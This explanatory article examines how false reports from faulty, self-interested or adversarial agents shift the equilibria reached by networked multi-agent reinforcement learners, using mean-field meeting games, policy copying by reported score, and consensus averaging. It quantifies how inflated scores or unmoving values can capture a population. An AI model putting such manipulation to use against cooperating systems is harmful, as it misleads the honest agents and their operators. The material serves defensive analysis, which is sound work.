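# How false reports shift the equilibrium that learning agents reach, and how many false reporters it takes

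## What learning agents share and how a report can be false

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents (robots, vehicles, sensors or programs) act in the same environment, and each adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward, a number it receives after every action. Each agent's reward depends on what the others do, so when one agent learns, the problem changes for the others. In many such systems the agents also exchange information while they learn, using a communication network, which is a graph of which agents can send messages to which. This exchange usually speeds up learning, but it also lets an agent that broadcasts false information, through a fault or by design, change what all the others end up doing.

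### A meeting game with four corners

*Networked Communication for Decentralised Agents in Mean-Field Games* (Benjamin and Abate, 2023) uses a game small enough for a running example. A population of simulated agents moves about a square grid with a target in each corner. At every step, an agent can move to a neighbouring square or stay put. An agent that shares a target with others earns the fraction of the population standing there with it, and every other agent gets −1. The experiments rescale these rewards to between 0 and 1, but the raw numbers are easier to follow. All four corners are equally good, and nobody tells the agents which one to use.

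A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, which here is each square. "Walk to the north-east corner and stay there" is a policy, and so is wandering at random. A best response is a policy that earns an agent as much as possible given what everyone else is doing. If 99 of 100 agents stand in the north-east corner, the last one's best response is to join them and earn 1, whereas standing alone in the south-west would earn it −1. The agents' policies form a Nash equilibrium when each is a best response to the others, so that no agent gains by changing only its own policy. The meeting game has at least four Nash equilibria, one for each corner.

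In coordination games like these, agents gain by doing what the others do, so several equilibria are usually possible. *Networked Communication for Decentralised Cooperative Agents in Mean-Field Control* (Benjamin and Abate, 2025) gives a formal version. Agent i's long-run return takes the form h(b(πᵢ), f(nᵢ)), where πᵢ is its policy, b measures how good that policy is in itself, nᵢ is the number of agents following the same policy, and both f and h increase in their arguments. A policy that never visits a target has a low b, and it gives a low return however many agents adopt it.

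Reasoning about each opponent is possible with 100 agents but not with 100,000, so a mean-field game replaces the individual agents with the distribution of the population, which here is the share of agents in each square. An equilibrium is then a policy and a distribution such that no other policy earns more against that distribution, and the distribution stays the same when everyone follows that policy. The mean-field solution approximates the game with N agents with an error of order 1/√N, so making the population a hundred times larger cuts the error bound by a factor of ten.

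The approximation allows some poor equilibria. Suppose that half of a very large population has settled in the north-east corner and half in the south-west. Each agent earns 0.5. An agent that crossed over would also earn 0.5, because one agent does not shift the distribution, so the split is an equilibrium. (With exactly 100 agents, the one that crossed would bring its new corner to 51 and earn 0.51, ignoring any penalty for walking, so the split is not quite an equilibrium in the finite game.) Exploitability, the usual measure, is how much an agent could gain by departing from the population's current policy. It is zero at a Nash equilibrium, so in the mean-field game it is zero both for the split population and for one gathered in a single corner, even though the gathered population earns twice as much. Benjamin and Abate therefore also record average return.

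The learned equilibrium is the joint behaviour at which the agents' learning settles, whether or not it is a Nash equilibrium of the true game. False reports affect this equilibrium by changing the course of the agents' learning, while the true game's rules and rewards stay the same.

### Why agents share information, and what they share

The simplest way to get 100 agents to one corner is to have a central controller learn a policy and send it to everyone. Most earlier work on mean-field games did this. But the controller is a bottleneck for computation and communication, and a single point of failure. Benjamin and Abate give the example of a city whose autonomous vehicles all depend on one server, so a server crash stops the whole road network. Alternatively, each agent can learn alone, but this is slow, and in the meeting game only chance encounters would then settle the choice of corner.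 Exchange between neighbours is a middle option between central control and learning alone. The network of neighbours can change over time, since physical robots typically reach only those within a broadcast radius and have different neighbours as they move.

Agents that each pursue their own reward need a reason to share their strategies. *Networked Communication for Mean-Field Games with Function Approximation and Empirical Mean-Field Estimation* (2024) points out that coordination gives them one, because an agent that does better when others follow its strategy has an incentive to tell them what it is. But an incentive to get others to adopt a strategy is not quite the same as an incentive to report its merits accurately.

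What the agents send one another falls into three types, and they fail differently.

Some agents share whole policies. In Benjamin and Abate's scheme, an agent broadcasts its policy and reports a score for how well it performs, and neighbours tend to adopt the policy with the highest score. Either the policy or the score can be false. For example, an agent might broadcast "go to the south-west" with a score that no agent there has ever earned. A receiver could check the score only by trying the policy. In a coordination game, the result depends on how many others are trying it at the same time, so an exaggerated score can become true if enough agents act on it.

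Others share value estimates, which they average. Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta (2021), in *Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning*, study agents that want to maximise the team's average reward, although each sees only its own reward and must keep it private. Each agent estimates the long-run reward to expect from each situation and the team's average reward. It sends the parameters of both estimates to its neighbours, then replaces its own parameters with a weighted average of its own and theirs, a step called consensus averaging. Repeating this step enough times spreads every agent's experience through the whole network. Because the messages contain only these parameters, a false one looks just like the estimate of an honest agent with unusual private rewards.

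The third type of message is a report of the sender's own action or payoff. Gadjov and Pavel (2021), in *Resilient Nash Equilibrium Seeking in the Partial Information Setting*, take the example of drones that must arrange themselves in a formation while each can see only the drones nearby. Every drone estimates where all the others are and updates its estimate from its neighbours' messages. Those messages include what the neighbours have heard about drones further off, so a false reporter can misstate other drones' positions as well as its own. Similarly, in the 2025 paper by Benjamin and Abate, each agent broadcasts the reward it has just received, tagged with an identity number so that no agent counts it twice. The agents pass along the rewards they have collected for several rounds, then use the average to estimate how the whole population is doing. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and a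 receiver has collected n of them, one false reward moves its average by at most 1/n, but the error has no limit if the receiver accepts any number.

Agents can also pool estimates of how the population is distributed, and even honest estimates contain error. Most mean-field theory assumes that agents observe this distribution correctly. *Learning, Misspecification, and Cognitive Arbitrage in Linear-Quadratic Network Games* (2026) instead assumes that agents see only their neighbourhood, infer the rest, and act on a picture that may differ systematically from the truth. Their decisions can still be acceptable and stable as long as the distortion stays small. A false report adds to this existing distortion, so there is less room for false reports than a theory of perfect observers would suggest.

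### Where false reports come from

An honest agent follows the agreed learning rule and reports truthfully. A false reporter is an agent whose broadcasts are untrue, whatever the reason. An agent that fails to learn but still reports truthfully is not a false reporter. For example, a slow agent whose update does not finish in time may truthfully broadcast last round's policy with last round's score.

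The simplest source of false reports is a broken agent, which Gadjov and Pavel model as one that intends to be truthful but whose transmitter sends the same constant at every step. *Adaptation Procedure in Misinformation Games* (Varsos, Papamichail and colleagues, 2024) adds information that was once correct but is now out of date, as when an accident reroutes a city's traffic and some drivers still plan their routes with the old map.

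A self-interested misreporter functions correctly and gains from being believed. Gadjov and Pavel distinguish it from a truthful agent by the constraints it follows. A truthful agent minimises its own cost under two constraints: its estimates must agree with what its neighbours tell it, and it must send out exactly what it estimates. A self-interested agent drops the second constraint if doing so lowers its cost, but it still uses its neighbours' reports because it needs to know what they are doing. That makes it more predictable than a hostile agent, which may have no stake in the game and aim only at disruption.

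Finally, the agent may be honest but the link corrupted, so that messages are jammed, dropped, or rewritten by an intruder. Gadjov and Pavel class all of these as adversarial because the receiver cannot tell the difference. Lee and Panagou (2026), in *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, treat corrupted links separately from corrupted agents. When only links are corrupted, the source still sends a true message, and a copy may arrive intact through another neighbour. They prove that in this case, with enough redundant routes and linear estimates, the agents learn exactly what they would have learned without the attack. When the agent itself sends a false message, every route delivers the same falsehood, and exact learning is in general impossible.

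Receivers can sometimes detect that a report is false. In Gadjov and Pavel's setting, an agent knows the cost it actually incurs and can compute the cost it would have incurred if its neighbours' reports were true. If the two costs differ, some report was false, but the agent cannot tell who sent it, except in special cases such as a game with only one opponent.

### The worst case, and two ways of counting

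Since a defender rarely knows which of these sources to expect, much of the theory assumes the worst. A Byzantine agent may send any message, including different messages to different neighbours. In the meeting game, it could tell agents in the north that the crowd is in the north-east and agents in the south that it is in the south-west. *Consensus of Multi-Agent Networks in the Presence of Adversaries* (LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, 2012) also defines a malicious agent, which may send any message but must send the same one to all its neighbours. The paper assumes that even the malicious agent knows the whole network, everyone's values and the other adversaries' plans. The malicious model is often realistic when agents communicate by open radio broadcast, because everybody in range hears the same signal, but only the Byzantine model is safe to use when agents send separate messages over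 separate links.

A guarantee against Byzantine agents also covers broken and greedy ones, but it requires more neighbours and more messages. An agent can do serious damage without Byzantine powers. The single adversary that Figura and colleagues analyse sends every neighbour the same values and simply leaves out the averaging step.

Each defence method is designed to withstand up to F false reporters, but F can be counted in two ways. The F-total count allows at most F false reporters in the whole network, while the F-local count allows at most F among each honest agent's neighbours, with no limit on the total. If 100 agents are split into ten clusters of ten, with links only inside clusters and one false reporter in each, the F-local count is 1 and the F-total count is 10. This example only illustrates the counting, since clusters with no links between them could not reach agreement with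 each other. A claim that a method "tolerates one false reporter" can therefore mean one in the whole network or one among each honest agent's neighbours, which could be many in total.

If the network changes over time, LeBlanc and colleagues require the F-local limit to hold at every moment. This is a demanding condition in the meeting game. Ten false reporters scattered over a large grid may have no honest neighbour in common. But once the agents start to succeed and gather in one corner, they are all in range of each other. If the false reporters gather there too, every honest agent has all ten as neighbours, and a defence designed for the scattered population can fail.

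Papers on corrupted links give F yet another meaning. In Lee and Panagou (2026), F is the number of messages an attacker can alter or drop in one time step, and all the agents are honest.

### Three kinds of damage

A false report may only select a different equilibrium of the true game. Suppose the designers halve the reward in the south-west corner, and a false reporter with an inflated score draws all 100 agents there. Each earns 0.5 instead of the 1 it could have earned in the north-east, and each can see from its own rewards that the score was exaggerated. But no agent gains by leaving, because the first to leave would be alone and get −1. The population is therefore at a Nash equilibrium with zero exploitability, and it would pass an exploitability test. Committed agents, which always promote one convention whatever the others do, can do the same damage to conventions. The tipping threshold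 is the smallest share of committed agents that overturns an established convention.

In other cases, learning settles on a point that is not an equilibrium of the true game. Suppose the rewards are equal again, and false counts of the crowd keep 40 agents in the south-west while 60 stand in the north-east. The 40 earn 0.4 each, and any one of them would earn 0.61 by crossing. They stay because their reports describe a different game. Varsos and colleagues call this kind of situation a misinformation game, in which players act on mistaken views of the game but receive the payoffs of the true one. Experience does not necessarily correct those views. In the procedure that Varsos and colleagues propose, players update their view with each payoff they receive, but they learn only about combinations of actions they have actually played, so they can settle while still wrong about the others.

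*Deception in Nash Equilibrium Seeking* (Tang, Javed and colleagues, 2024) constructs a case in which one of two firms profits by deceiving the other. Neither firm knows its own profit function, so each makes small, regular variations in its price and observes how its profit responds. The deceiver knows the pattern of its rival's variations and adds the same pattern to its own price, so the rival attributes to its own price changes an effect that is partly due to the deceiver's. The rival concludes that buyers dislike the deceiver more than they do, raises its price above the Nash level, and loses profit while the deceiver gains. The prices converge to a stable Nash equilibrium, but of a different game from the one the firms are playing. The firms exchange no messages, and the deceiver needs inside knowledge of its rival's method, so we can infer little from the example about how easy such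 an attack would be over a communication network. The example does show that orderly convergence is not evidence of honest information. *Non-Holonomic Gradient Play* (2026) reaches a similar result for a broader class of learning dynamics: a privileged agent can bias where the others settle by manipulating only its own inputs, and the shifted resting point remains stable as long as the deception is mild.

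Finally, learning may never settle. A false reporter that promotes the north-east in one round and the south-west in the next can keep honest agents walking back and forth. For agents that average their values, Lee and Panagou (2025) note in *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* that a connected network is guaranteed to reach agreement if all agents are honest, but not if some misbehave. This failure is at least visible. Figura and colleagues consider it less harmful than the outcome they prove, in which learning converges normally but one adversary leads every other agent to maximise the adversary's objective.

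Methods are held to different standards of success, and the standard determines which of these outcomes a method prevents. LeBlanc and colleagues require honest agents to agree and to keep their values within the range in which they started. If honest estimates start between 0.2 and 0.8 with an average of 0.5, agreement on 0.8 meets this standard, even if a false reporter chose that value. Many later methods for averaged value estimates come with a guarantee of ending near the attack-free result, but Lee and Panagou observe in their 2026 paper that how near is generally hard to work out. A figure for F therefore means little unless the reader knows which guarantee it applies to.

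### The question left open

In a closing discussion of their scheme's limitations, Benjamin and Abate write that malfunctioning agents or adversaries could poison the equilibrium by broadcasting untrue policy information. They leave open how much false information, from how many agents, would change the equilibrium, and add that real applications may need to compute this and guard against false information. Their 2025 paper does test communication failures, but in those the receiver gets no message rather than a false one.

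How many false reporters it takes to shift the equilibrium depends on the learning rule, the limits on messages, and the network. If an agent averages 100 reported rewards once, each between 0 and 1, one false report can cause an error of at most 0.01. If agents repeatedly average their estimates with each other's, one agent that never changes its own can bring all the others to its value. The limits on messages include whether a sender must tell everyone the same thing, whether receivers reject numbers outside a plausible range, and whether one agent can pose as several. With trimming, in which an agent discards the most extreme values it receives before averaging the rest, the best-connected networks withstand malicious agents up to just under half of the population. Sparser networks withstand fewer, depending on their r-robustness. A network is r-robust if, of any two groups of agents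 with no members in common, at least one contains an agent with r or more neighbours outside its group.

This determines the order of work for someone who has to quantify the effect of false reports on a particular system. The first step is to list what the agents share and who could falsify it. The second is to estimate the damage under the learning rule in use, since false reports affect agents to different degrees depending on whether they copy the best-scored policy, average estimates or respond to reported actions. The third is to calculate how many false reporters the network tolerates or, for a convention, what share of committed agents overturns it. Safeguards come next, because most of them take F as an input and fail without warning when the true number of false reporters is higher. The last step is to plant false reporters in a learning population and observe the result, since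 the proofs assume conditions such as accurate scores, fixed networks and simple estimates, which a deployed system may not provide.

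## Estimating the damage when agents copy the best reported policy

When agents share whole policies, one false message can replace everything an honest agent has learned. How often that happens depends on how agents choose whom to copy. Benjamin and Abate specify their rule for this choice in full but ran the algorithm only with truthful agents, so the figures here for false reporters are calculated from the rule, not measured.

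### One iteration of the algorithm

The algorithm repeats a cycle, called an iteration, 200 or 400 times. In each iteration, every agent goes through the same steps (the numbers are for the 8×8 grid):

1. It follows its current policy for 500 steps and stores each move and reward in a memory. It then works through the memory 100 times in random order to build a table of values. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the total reward to expect after taking action a in square s. A reward t steps ahead counts for only 0.9ᵗ of its size.
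2. It updates its policy. In each square, actions with higher values become more likely, with a penalty for moving far from the old policy.
3. It scores the new policy by following it for 100 steps and adding up the discounted rewards. This sum is the reported score, σ.
4. It broadcasts its policy and score to every agent in range.
5. It chooses one policy from those it has received and its own, at random but with a preference for high scores, and adopts it.
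6. It takes over the score that came with that policy.

Steps 4 to 6 repeat for C communication rounds, and C is 1 in the main experiments. In the next iteration, every agent scores its policy afresh. The chance that agent i adopts the policy of agent j in step 5 is

Pr(i adopts j) = exp(σⱼ/τ) / Σₓ exp(σₓ/τ),

where the sum runs over agent i and all its neighbours. The number τ is called the temperature. When it is close to zero, the agent practically always takes the policy with the highest score. When it is very high, the agent picks almost at random. At no point does the agent check a score it has received.

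### The chance of copying a false policy

Suppose an agent chooses among m honest policies, including its own, that all have the same score, and f false ones whose claimed scores are higher by a gap g. The formula then simplifies to

P(adopting a false policy) = f / (f + m·exp(−g/τ)).

Suppose nine honest agents score 5 and one false reporter claims 10. At temperature 1, an honest agent adopts the false policy with a chance of about 94%. At temperature 100 the chance is 10.5%, barely more than the 10% of a random pick. But if the false reporter claims 1005 instead, the chance at temperature 100 is over 99.9%. The chance depends on the gap between the scores divided by the temperature, so a false reporter that can claim any number can make adoption almost certain at any temperature.

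| Temperature | Claim of 10 against 9 honest scores of 5 | Claim of 10 against 99 honest scores of 5 | Claim of 1005 against 9 honest scores of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 | 94.3% | 60.0% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 15.5% | 1.6% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 10.5% | 1.1% | over 99.9% |

A true score cannot be 1005. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so even an agent that earned 1 at every step forever would score 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. A range check that rejects any score above 10 removes the last column of the table. It does not affect the other two columns, because a claimed score of 10 is just possible.

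The number of false reporters matters much more at high temperatures than at low ones. At temperature 0.1, a single claim of 10 is decisive, and a second adds nothing. At temperature 100, with the range check in place, the false reporters' influence is roughly proportional to their number. For example, three false reporters among ten agents get their policies adopted about 31% of the time.

Honest scores are rarely all equal, and the highest one has the most effect on whether agents adopt the false policy. If one of the nine honest agents scores 9 and the other eight score 4.5, the average is still 5, but the chance of adopting the false policy at temperature 1 falls from 94% to 71%. A false reporter therefore has the most influence early, before any honest agent has found a good policy.

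A high temperature also hides real differences between policies, so setting one and checking the range is not a complete solution. At temperature 100, an agent is only 1.1 times as likely to adopt a policy with a true score of 10 as one with a true score of 0. When Benjamin and Abate fixed the temperature at 100, communicating agents in the meeting game did no better than agents learning alone. In a second game, which rewards agents for gathering anywhere on the grid, agents with some broadcast ranges still earned more than lone learners, but they did worse than with a changing temperature.

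Their main experiments instead raise the temperature in steps, multiplying it by ten every ten iterations. In a run of 200 iterations, the published formula gives a starting value of 10⁻¹⁶ and a final value of 10,000. This schedule is meant to let agents copy the best policies quickly at first, and later to keep them from being misled by a poor policy that got a lucky score. The temperature is 0.1 or lower for about the first 150 iterations, when even a small exaggeration usually succeeds. It is 100 or higher for about the last 30, when a false reporter whose claims are capped at 10 has almost no advantage over anyone else. Without a range check, no period is safe, because a claim of one million succeeds even at temperature 10,000.

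### How far a false score travels

An honest agent that adopts a false policy also adopts its false score, and it broadcasts both if there is another communication round. Near temperature zero, every agent takes the highest score in its range. If the false score is the highest in the network, it spreads one link further from the false reporter each round, so it reaches everyone in at most as many rounds as the network's diameter (the number of links between the two agents furthest apart). This assumes that the network is connected and does not change between rounds.

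Ten robots in a line, each hearing only the robots next to it, form a network with a diameter of 9, so a false score takes nine rounds to get from one end to the other. If it starts at one of the two middle robots, it reaches everyone in five rounds. If all ten robots can hear each other, it takes one round.

At higher temperatures the spread depends on chance, but each agent that carries the false score makes others more likely to adopt it. Suppose ten agents are all in range of each other, with nine honest scores of 5, one claim of 10 and a temperature of 1. After the first round, an average of 8.5 of the nine honest agents carry the false score. An agent choosing in the second round typically sees nine claims of 10 and one honest score, so its chance of adopting the false policy is over 99.9%.

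The convergence theorems in the same paper help show which part of a false report does the harm. They cover scores unrelated to a policy's quality, such as random numbers or numbers based on an agent's identity. If agents copy at random, the guarantee is the same as for agents learning alone. If they consistently prefer some scores to others, the error bound lies between the bound for lone learners and the bound for a central controller. The bound improves because the population then has fewer different policies, which makes each agent's value estimates less biased.

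Benjamin and Abate note that central control is a special case of their scheme, where one agent always has the highest score and everyone ends up with its policy. A false reporter that always claims the highest score takes this position. If it learned its policy honestly, the theory predicts no harm, and the population behaves as if it had a central controller. The harm comes from combining an inflated score with a bad policy.

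The theorems also indicate that, near temperature zero on a fixed network of diameter d, the differences between agents' policies shrink to roughly (1 − 1/d)^C of their original size after C rounds, and to zero once C reaches d. With a diameter of 5, 80% of the differences remain after one round and 41% after four. More rounds therefore bring the population closer to the performance of central control, but they also spread a false policy further.

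A longer broadcast range involves the same trade-off. The experiments use ranges from 0.2 to 1.0 of the grid's diagonal, and at 1.0 every agent hears every other agent. On a larger 16×16 grid, only agents with ranges of 0.8 or 1.0 clearly outperformed lone learners in the meeting game. At those ranges, one false reporter can also reach all or most of the population in a single round.

False information can spread less far than this. *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (2026) simulates a population that must contribute enough to reach a threshold. Some individuals rely on messages about where the threshold lies, while others buy the true figure or ignore messages. By the end of an attack, between 30% and 66% of the individuals directly linked to a false source had received false information. The share was never above 17% two links away, and was close to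 zero beyond that. These percentages don't apply to agents that copy the best reported policy, because the learning rule is different. But the copying rule has no equivalent of the individuals who buy the true figure or ignore messages, and near temperature zero nothing weakens a false score as it passes from agent to agent within an iteration.

### What the next iteration corrects

With C = 1, a false score reaches only the false reporter's direct neighbours. In the next iteration, those neighbours discard the copied score, follow the false policy, make one small update and report what they actually earned. If the policy leads away from all four corners, their scores will be low, so agents further away will not copy their policies.

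This correction limits how far the false policy spreads, but the false reporter broadcasts again at the end of every iteration, and near temperature zero its direct neighbours copy it each time. What they learn between broadcasts makes little difference, because learning is much slower than copying. In these experiments, one update can change the probability of an action by at most 0.1 (the learning rate of 0.01 times the largest possible value of 10). An agent that has copied a policy of always going left in some square therefore needs at least ten updates of its own to stop going left there completely, whereas copying can change its whole policy at once. It can recover faster by copying a better policy from an honest neighbour, but only if that neighbour's score is comparable to the false one.

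In a large population, a false reporter does very little harm unless other agents copy its policy. Benjamin and Abate use an earlier result that bounds the error in an agent's value estimates. One term in the bound is the total difference between the agents' policies divided by the number of agents. Two policies can differ by at most 2 on the scale used, so one false reporter among 250 agents adds at most 2/250, or 0.008, to this term (before multiplying by a constant that depends on the game). If 100 agents copy the false reporter, the maximum rises to about 0.8.

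The harm from a one-time false report can also be limited if the game has a single equilibrium. The theorems assume this, and also that each iteration multiplies a policy's distance from the equilibrium by some factor L below 1, apart from estimation errors. Suppose that all agents copy a false policy once, and that this policy still tries every action occasionally. Their distance from the equilibrium is then at most 2, and after n more iterations it is at most 2Lⁿ plus the usual errors. If L were 0.9, the 2Lⁿ term would fall to about 0.01 after 50 iterations. The false report would delay the population's learning, as restarting it would, but would not change where it ends.

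The meeting game has at least four equilibria, so this reassurance does not apply to it.

### How a false policy becomes a good one

The correction depends on honest agents finding out that the false policy is bad. In a coordination game, that policy may no longer be bad by the time they test it. All agents score their policies at the same time, so a policy's score depends on how many agents are following it as well as on how good it is in itself.

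Suppose that 250 agents are still wandering evenly over the 64 squares, about four to a square, and that the south-west corner again gives only half the reward. A false reporter broadcasts "go to the south-west and stay there" with a score of 10. Its signal covers nine squares, so about 35 agents, counting the false reporter, end up with this policy. They need at most 14 steps to reach the corner and have 500 before they next score their policies. Once there, each earns 0.5 × 35/250 = 0.07 per step in the game's original units. That is far below the claimed score, but the wanderers get −1 on almost every step, so the policy now has the best true score in the population.

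The false reporter is no longer needed after this point, because the honest agents in the south-west now broadcast a true score higher than anyone else's. Others copy them, and each new arrival raises the score further. If everyone ends up there, one false report from one agent has been enough to bring the population to the poorer equilibrium.

Timing is crucial in this example. If 18 honest agents had already gathered in a corner with the full reward, each would have earned 18/250 = 0.072, slightly more than the 35 in the south-west, and honest copying would have favoured their corner. If the whole population had already gathered there, the south-west would have needed at least 167 of the 250 agents before its true score became the higher one. (The number of agents that never change their minds that it takes to overturn a settled convention is a separate question, which depends on how the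 others respond to them.)

A settled population may still be vulnerable, though. Once all the agents stand in one corner, they are close enough for a single broadcast to reach everyone. Their own scores are now close to 10, which protects them by leaving little room for exaggeration if they check that reported scores are within the possible range. If 249 honest agents score 9.9 and a false reporter claims 10, each honest agent has a 1.1% chance of copying it at temperature 0.1. At temperature 0.01, the chance is 98.9%, easily enough to bring 167 agents to the south-west. Whether a settled population resists false reports therefore depends on whether the temperature has risen enough by the time it settles.

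The proofs in the 2025 paper by Benjamin and Abate avoid this complication by assuming that all policies are different when agents score them. Under that assumption, no policy benefits from having followers, and a higher score must mean a better policy. The assumption becomes unrealistic after a few rounds of copying, because many agents then hold nearly the same policy, and a high score could mean that a policy is good or only that it is popular.

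The same paper covers anti-coordination games, in which agents gain by doing different things, such as spreading out to cover an area. In these games, the correction gets stronger as a false policy spreads. If 35 agents copy the instruction to stand in one square, they crowd each other, their true scores fall, and others have less reason to copy them. An attacker who could decide the meeting game with one false report would have to keep making false reports indefinitely in a game like this.

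### What the experiments measured

In their main experiments, Benjamin and Abate put 250 agents on the 8×8 grid and ran each setting with ten random seeds. With only one communication round per iteration, the communicating agents learned much faster than agents learning alone. In the gathering game, lone learners hardly improved, while communicating agents with every range except the shortest matched the central controller and sometimes did better. In the meeting game, even agents with the shortest range earned far more than lone learners. These results show how strongly copying steers a population when the scores are true, but they don't directly measure the effect of a false one.

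In the first of two further robustness tests, each agent's policy update had a 50% chance of failing in each iteration, in which case the agent kept its old policy. The communicating agents outperformed the lone learners and, for long periods, learned faster than the centrally controlled population, because agents whose updates had succeeded passed their policies on to the rest.

This is not evidence that the scheme tolerates 50% false reporters, because agents whose updates fail still report truthfully. If their old policies are poor, their scores are low and others ignore them, so failures only reduce the supply of good policies. A false score makes others prefer a bad policy to the good ones available. *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* shows how much this can matter in simulations with a different learning rule. In one setting, the population succeeded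 81% of the time without an attack, 41% when 20 sources went silent, and 12% when 20 sources sent biased information. After the biased sources had gone, the shortfall lasted for about 1,000 generations and was three to four times as large as after the silent ones.

The second robustness test started with 50 agents and added 200 more partway through. The newcomers quickly picked up what the original agents had learned, and with the longest broadcast range the meeting game showed no disturbance, but the lone learners suffered a serious setback. This fast copying also creates a risk. The newcomers have no good policies of their own, so they will follow whichever policy is reported with the best score. A false reporter among the original 50 would have the same easy access to the 200 as its honest neighbours, so a population is particularly vulnerable when it expands.

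### Larger populations and neural networks

The later versions keep the copying rule but replace the table of values with a neural network, and agents broadcast the network's parameters. *Networked Communication for Mean-Field Games with Function Approximation and Empirical Mean-Field Estimation* tests 500 agents on grids of up to 100×100 squares. Communicating agents beat both lone learners and a central controller, and by a wider margin than in the earlier versions. The margin is wider because neural networks make updates vary more in quality, so agents gain more by choosing among them. A central controller passes on its own update whether it is good or bad, while communicating agents tend to pick one that is better than average.

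The proof of this advantage assumes that the scores rank the policies correctly. One false score breaks that assumption and can turn the advantage into a weakness. If the designers choose one of the 500 agents at random as the central controller, they have a 1 in 500 chance of choosing the single false reporter, whereas agents that copy the highest score choose it almost every time. The paper also finds that communication raises returns in a game that rewards spreading out, so self-interested agents have a reason to use such a scheme even where they do not gain by acting alike, and using it exposes them to false reports.

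The 2025 version by Benjamin and Abate has 500 cooperative agents on a 20×20 grid, with five trials in each of six games. The agents now learn to raise the population's average reward, but they still score policies by their own rewards, because the average would not show which policies are better. They compute each score over 20 steps instead of 100, which lowers the highest possible score from 10 to about 8.8, so a range check could use that lower maximum.

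The smaller temperature range matters more to a defender. The temperature rises only from 0.001 to 1, so training has no final period of nearly random copying in which a false reporter loses its advantage, and the algorithm returns whatever policies the agents hold after the last round. Suppose that all 500 agents are in range of each other and that one false reporter claims 5 points more than the others score. In the last round, at temperature 1, each honest agent has a 23% chance of copying it, so about 114 of the 499 would finish training with the false policy. Under the earlier schedule, which ends at 10,000, the expected number would be one.

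The 2025 paper also comes closest to measuring the effect of false scores. In one test, the agents kept the temperature near zero throughout, so they always copied the policy with the highest score. Average returns were generally lower and varied more than with the rising temperature. The cause was honest error, since 20 steps give only a rough estimate and the highest score sometimes went to a policy that had been lucky. Such errors favour a different policy each time and tend to even out, whereas a false reporter can favour the same policy in every iteration. The test therefore probably understates the damage a false reporter would do at the same temperature.

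In another test, 90% of communication links failed, including those from the central controller. The communicating agents performed almost as well as before, and in most of the games their results varied less, probably because very bad policies could no longer spread quickly. The test involved no false messages. However, 10 or 50 communication rounds also brought little improvement over one, and together these results suggest that a designer can restrict copying quite severely with little harm to learning. With one round per iteration, a false score reaches only the false reporter's direct neighbours, and it reaches fewer of them when fewer links work.

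## Estimating the damage when agents average their neighbours' values

A single round of averaging limits the effect of a false report more than copying does, because an agent that averages 100 values gives each a weight of only 1%. But agents that use consensus averaging repeat it after every learning step, often thousands of times in a run, so the influence of a false reporter that keeps sending the same value can accumulate.

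### One agent that never updates

In symbols, one round of averaging is

xᵢ(t+1) = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ xⱼ(t),

where xᵢ(t) is agent i's value after t rounds, and the weights aᵢⱼ are not negative and add up to 1 for each agent i.

Suppose that five agents all hear each other and give every value, including their own, a weight of 1/5. Four are honest and start with the values 3, 4, 6 and 7. The fifth broadcasts 10 in every round and never changes it. After one round, each honest agent holds (3 + 4 + 6 + 7 + 10)/5 = 6. After two rounds it holds (4 × 6 + 10)/5 = 6.8, and after three 7.44. If y is the honest agents' average and z the false value, each round gives

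y(t+1) = 0.8 y(t) + 0.2 z, so z − y(t+1) = 0.8 (z − y(t)).

The gap between the honest agents' values and the false value shrinks by 20% each round. About 11% of the gap is left after 10 rounds and 1% after 20, when the honest agents hold 9.94. Their starting values affect only the size of the initial gap.

Most of this damage occurs because the fifth agent never updates its value. If it had started at 10 and then averaged like the others, all five would have reached 6 in the first round and stayed there, 1 above the honest agents' average of 5.

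In a larger population of N agents that all hear each other, f agents that never move from the same false value multiply the gap between that value and the honest agents' values by 1 − f/N each round. One false reporter among 100 agents takes 459 rounds to shrink the gap to 1% of its original size, and ten take 44. One is therefore enough to bring the honest agents to the false value, and adding more only speeds this up.

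The same happens on sparser networks. Abrahamsson, Danev and Larsson (2019), in *Opinion Dynamics with Random Actions and a Stubborn Agent*, collect the honest agents' values in a list y, the weights they give each other in a matrix Q, and the weights they give the unmoving agent in a list r. One round is then y(t+1) = Qy(t) + rz. An honest agent that listens to the unmoving agent has less than its full weight left for honest ones, so its row of Q adds up to less than 1. If messages can pass from every honest agent to every other, directly or through intermediaries, this loss eventually affects them all, and Qᵗ shrinks to zero. The starting values enter only through the term Qᵗy(0), so they disappear. What remains is

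y = (I − Q)⁻¹ r z,

where I is the identity matrix. Because each agent's weights add up to 1, (I − Q)⁻¹r is a list of ones, and every honest agent ends at z. Earlier work had assumed that all the honest agents give the unmoving one some weight. Abrahamsson and colleagues prove that it is enough if one of them does.

A sparse network delays the shift. Ghaderi and Srikant (2012), in *Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks*, derive bounds on how long agents take to settle when each averages only its neighbours' values. With 101 agents, one of them unmoving, the gap between its value and the others' takes about 100 rounds to fall to 37% of its original size if every agent hears all the others. In a ring, where each agent hears only the two beside it, this takes about 2,070 rounds by exact calculation, and their upper bound is 2,550. A run of 200 rounds on the ring would end before the agents farthest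 from the unmoving one had moved much.

### Several false reporters, and where they are

If several agents never update, z becomes a vector of their values and r becomes a matrix R of the weights that honest agents give them. The honest agents' values converge to y = (I − Q)⁻¹Rz. Each row of (I − Q)⁻¹R sums to 1, so each honest agent's final value is a weighted average of the values of those that never update.

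Ghaderi and Srikant show how to calculate those weights from the network. A random walk starts at an honest agent, moves to a neighbour at each step with probabilities equal to the averaging weights, and stops when it reaches an unmoving agent. The chance that it stops at a particular unmoving agent is the weight of that agent's value in the honest agent's final value. If all agents hear each other and use equal weights, the chances are equal, so two false reporters, one broadcasting 0 and the other 10, bring all the honest agents to 5.

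On other networks, conflicting false values leave the honest agents in permanent disagreement. For example, suppose each robot in a line of ten averages the values of the robots next to it. If the two at the ends always broadcast 0 and 9 instead, the eight between them settle at 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 8. An operator could notice this disagreement, but when all the false reporters broadcast the same value, the agents agree completely and the operator could mistake that for success.

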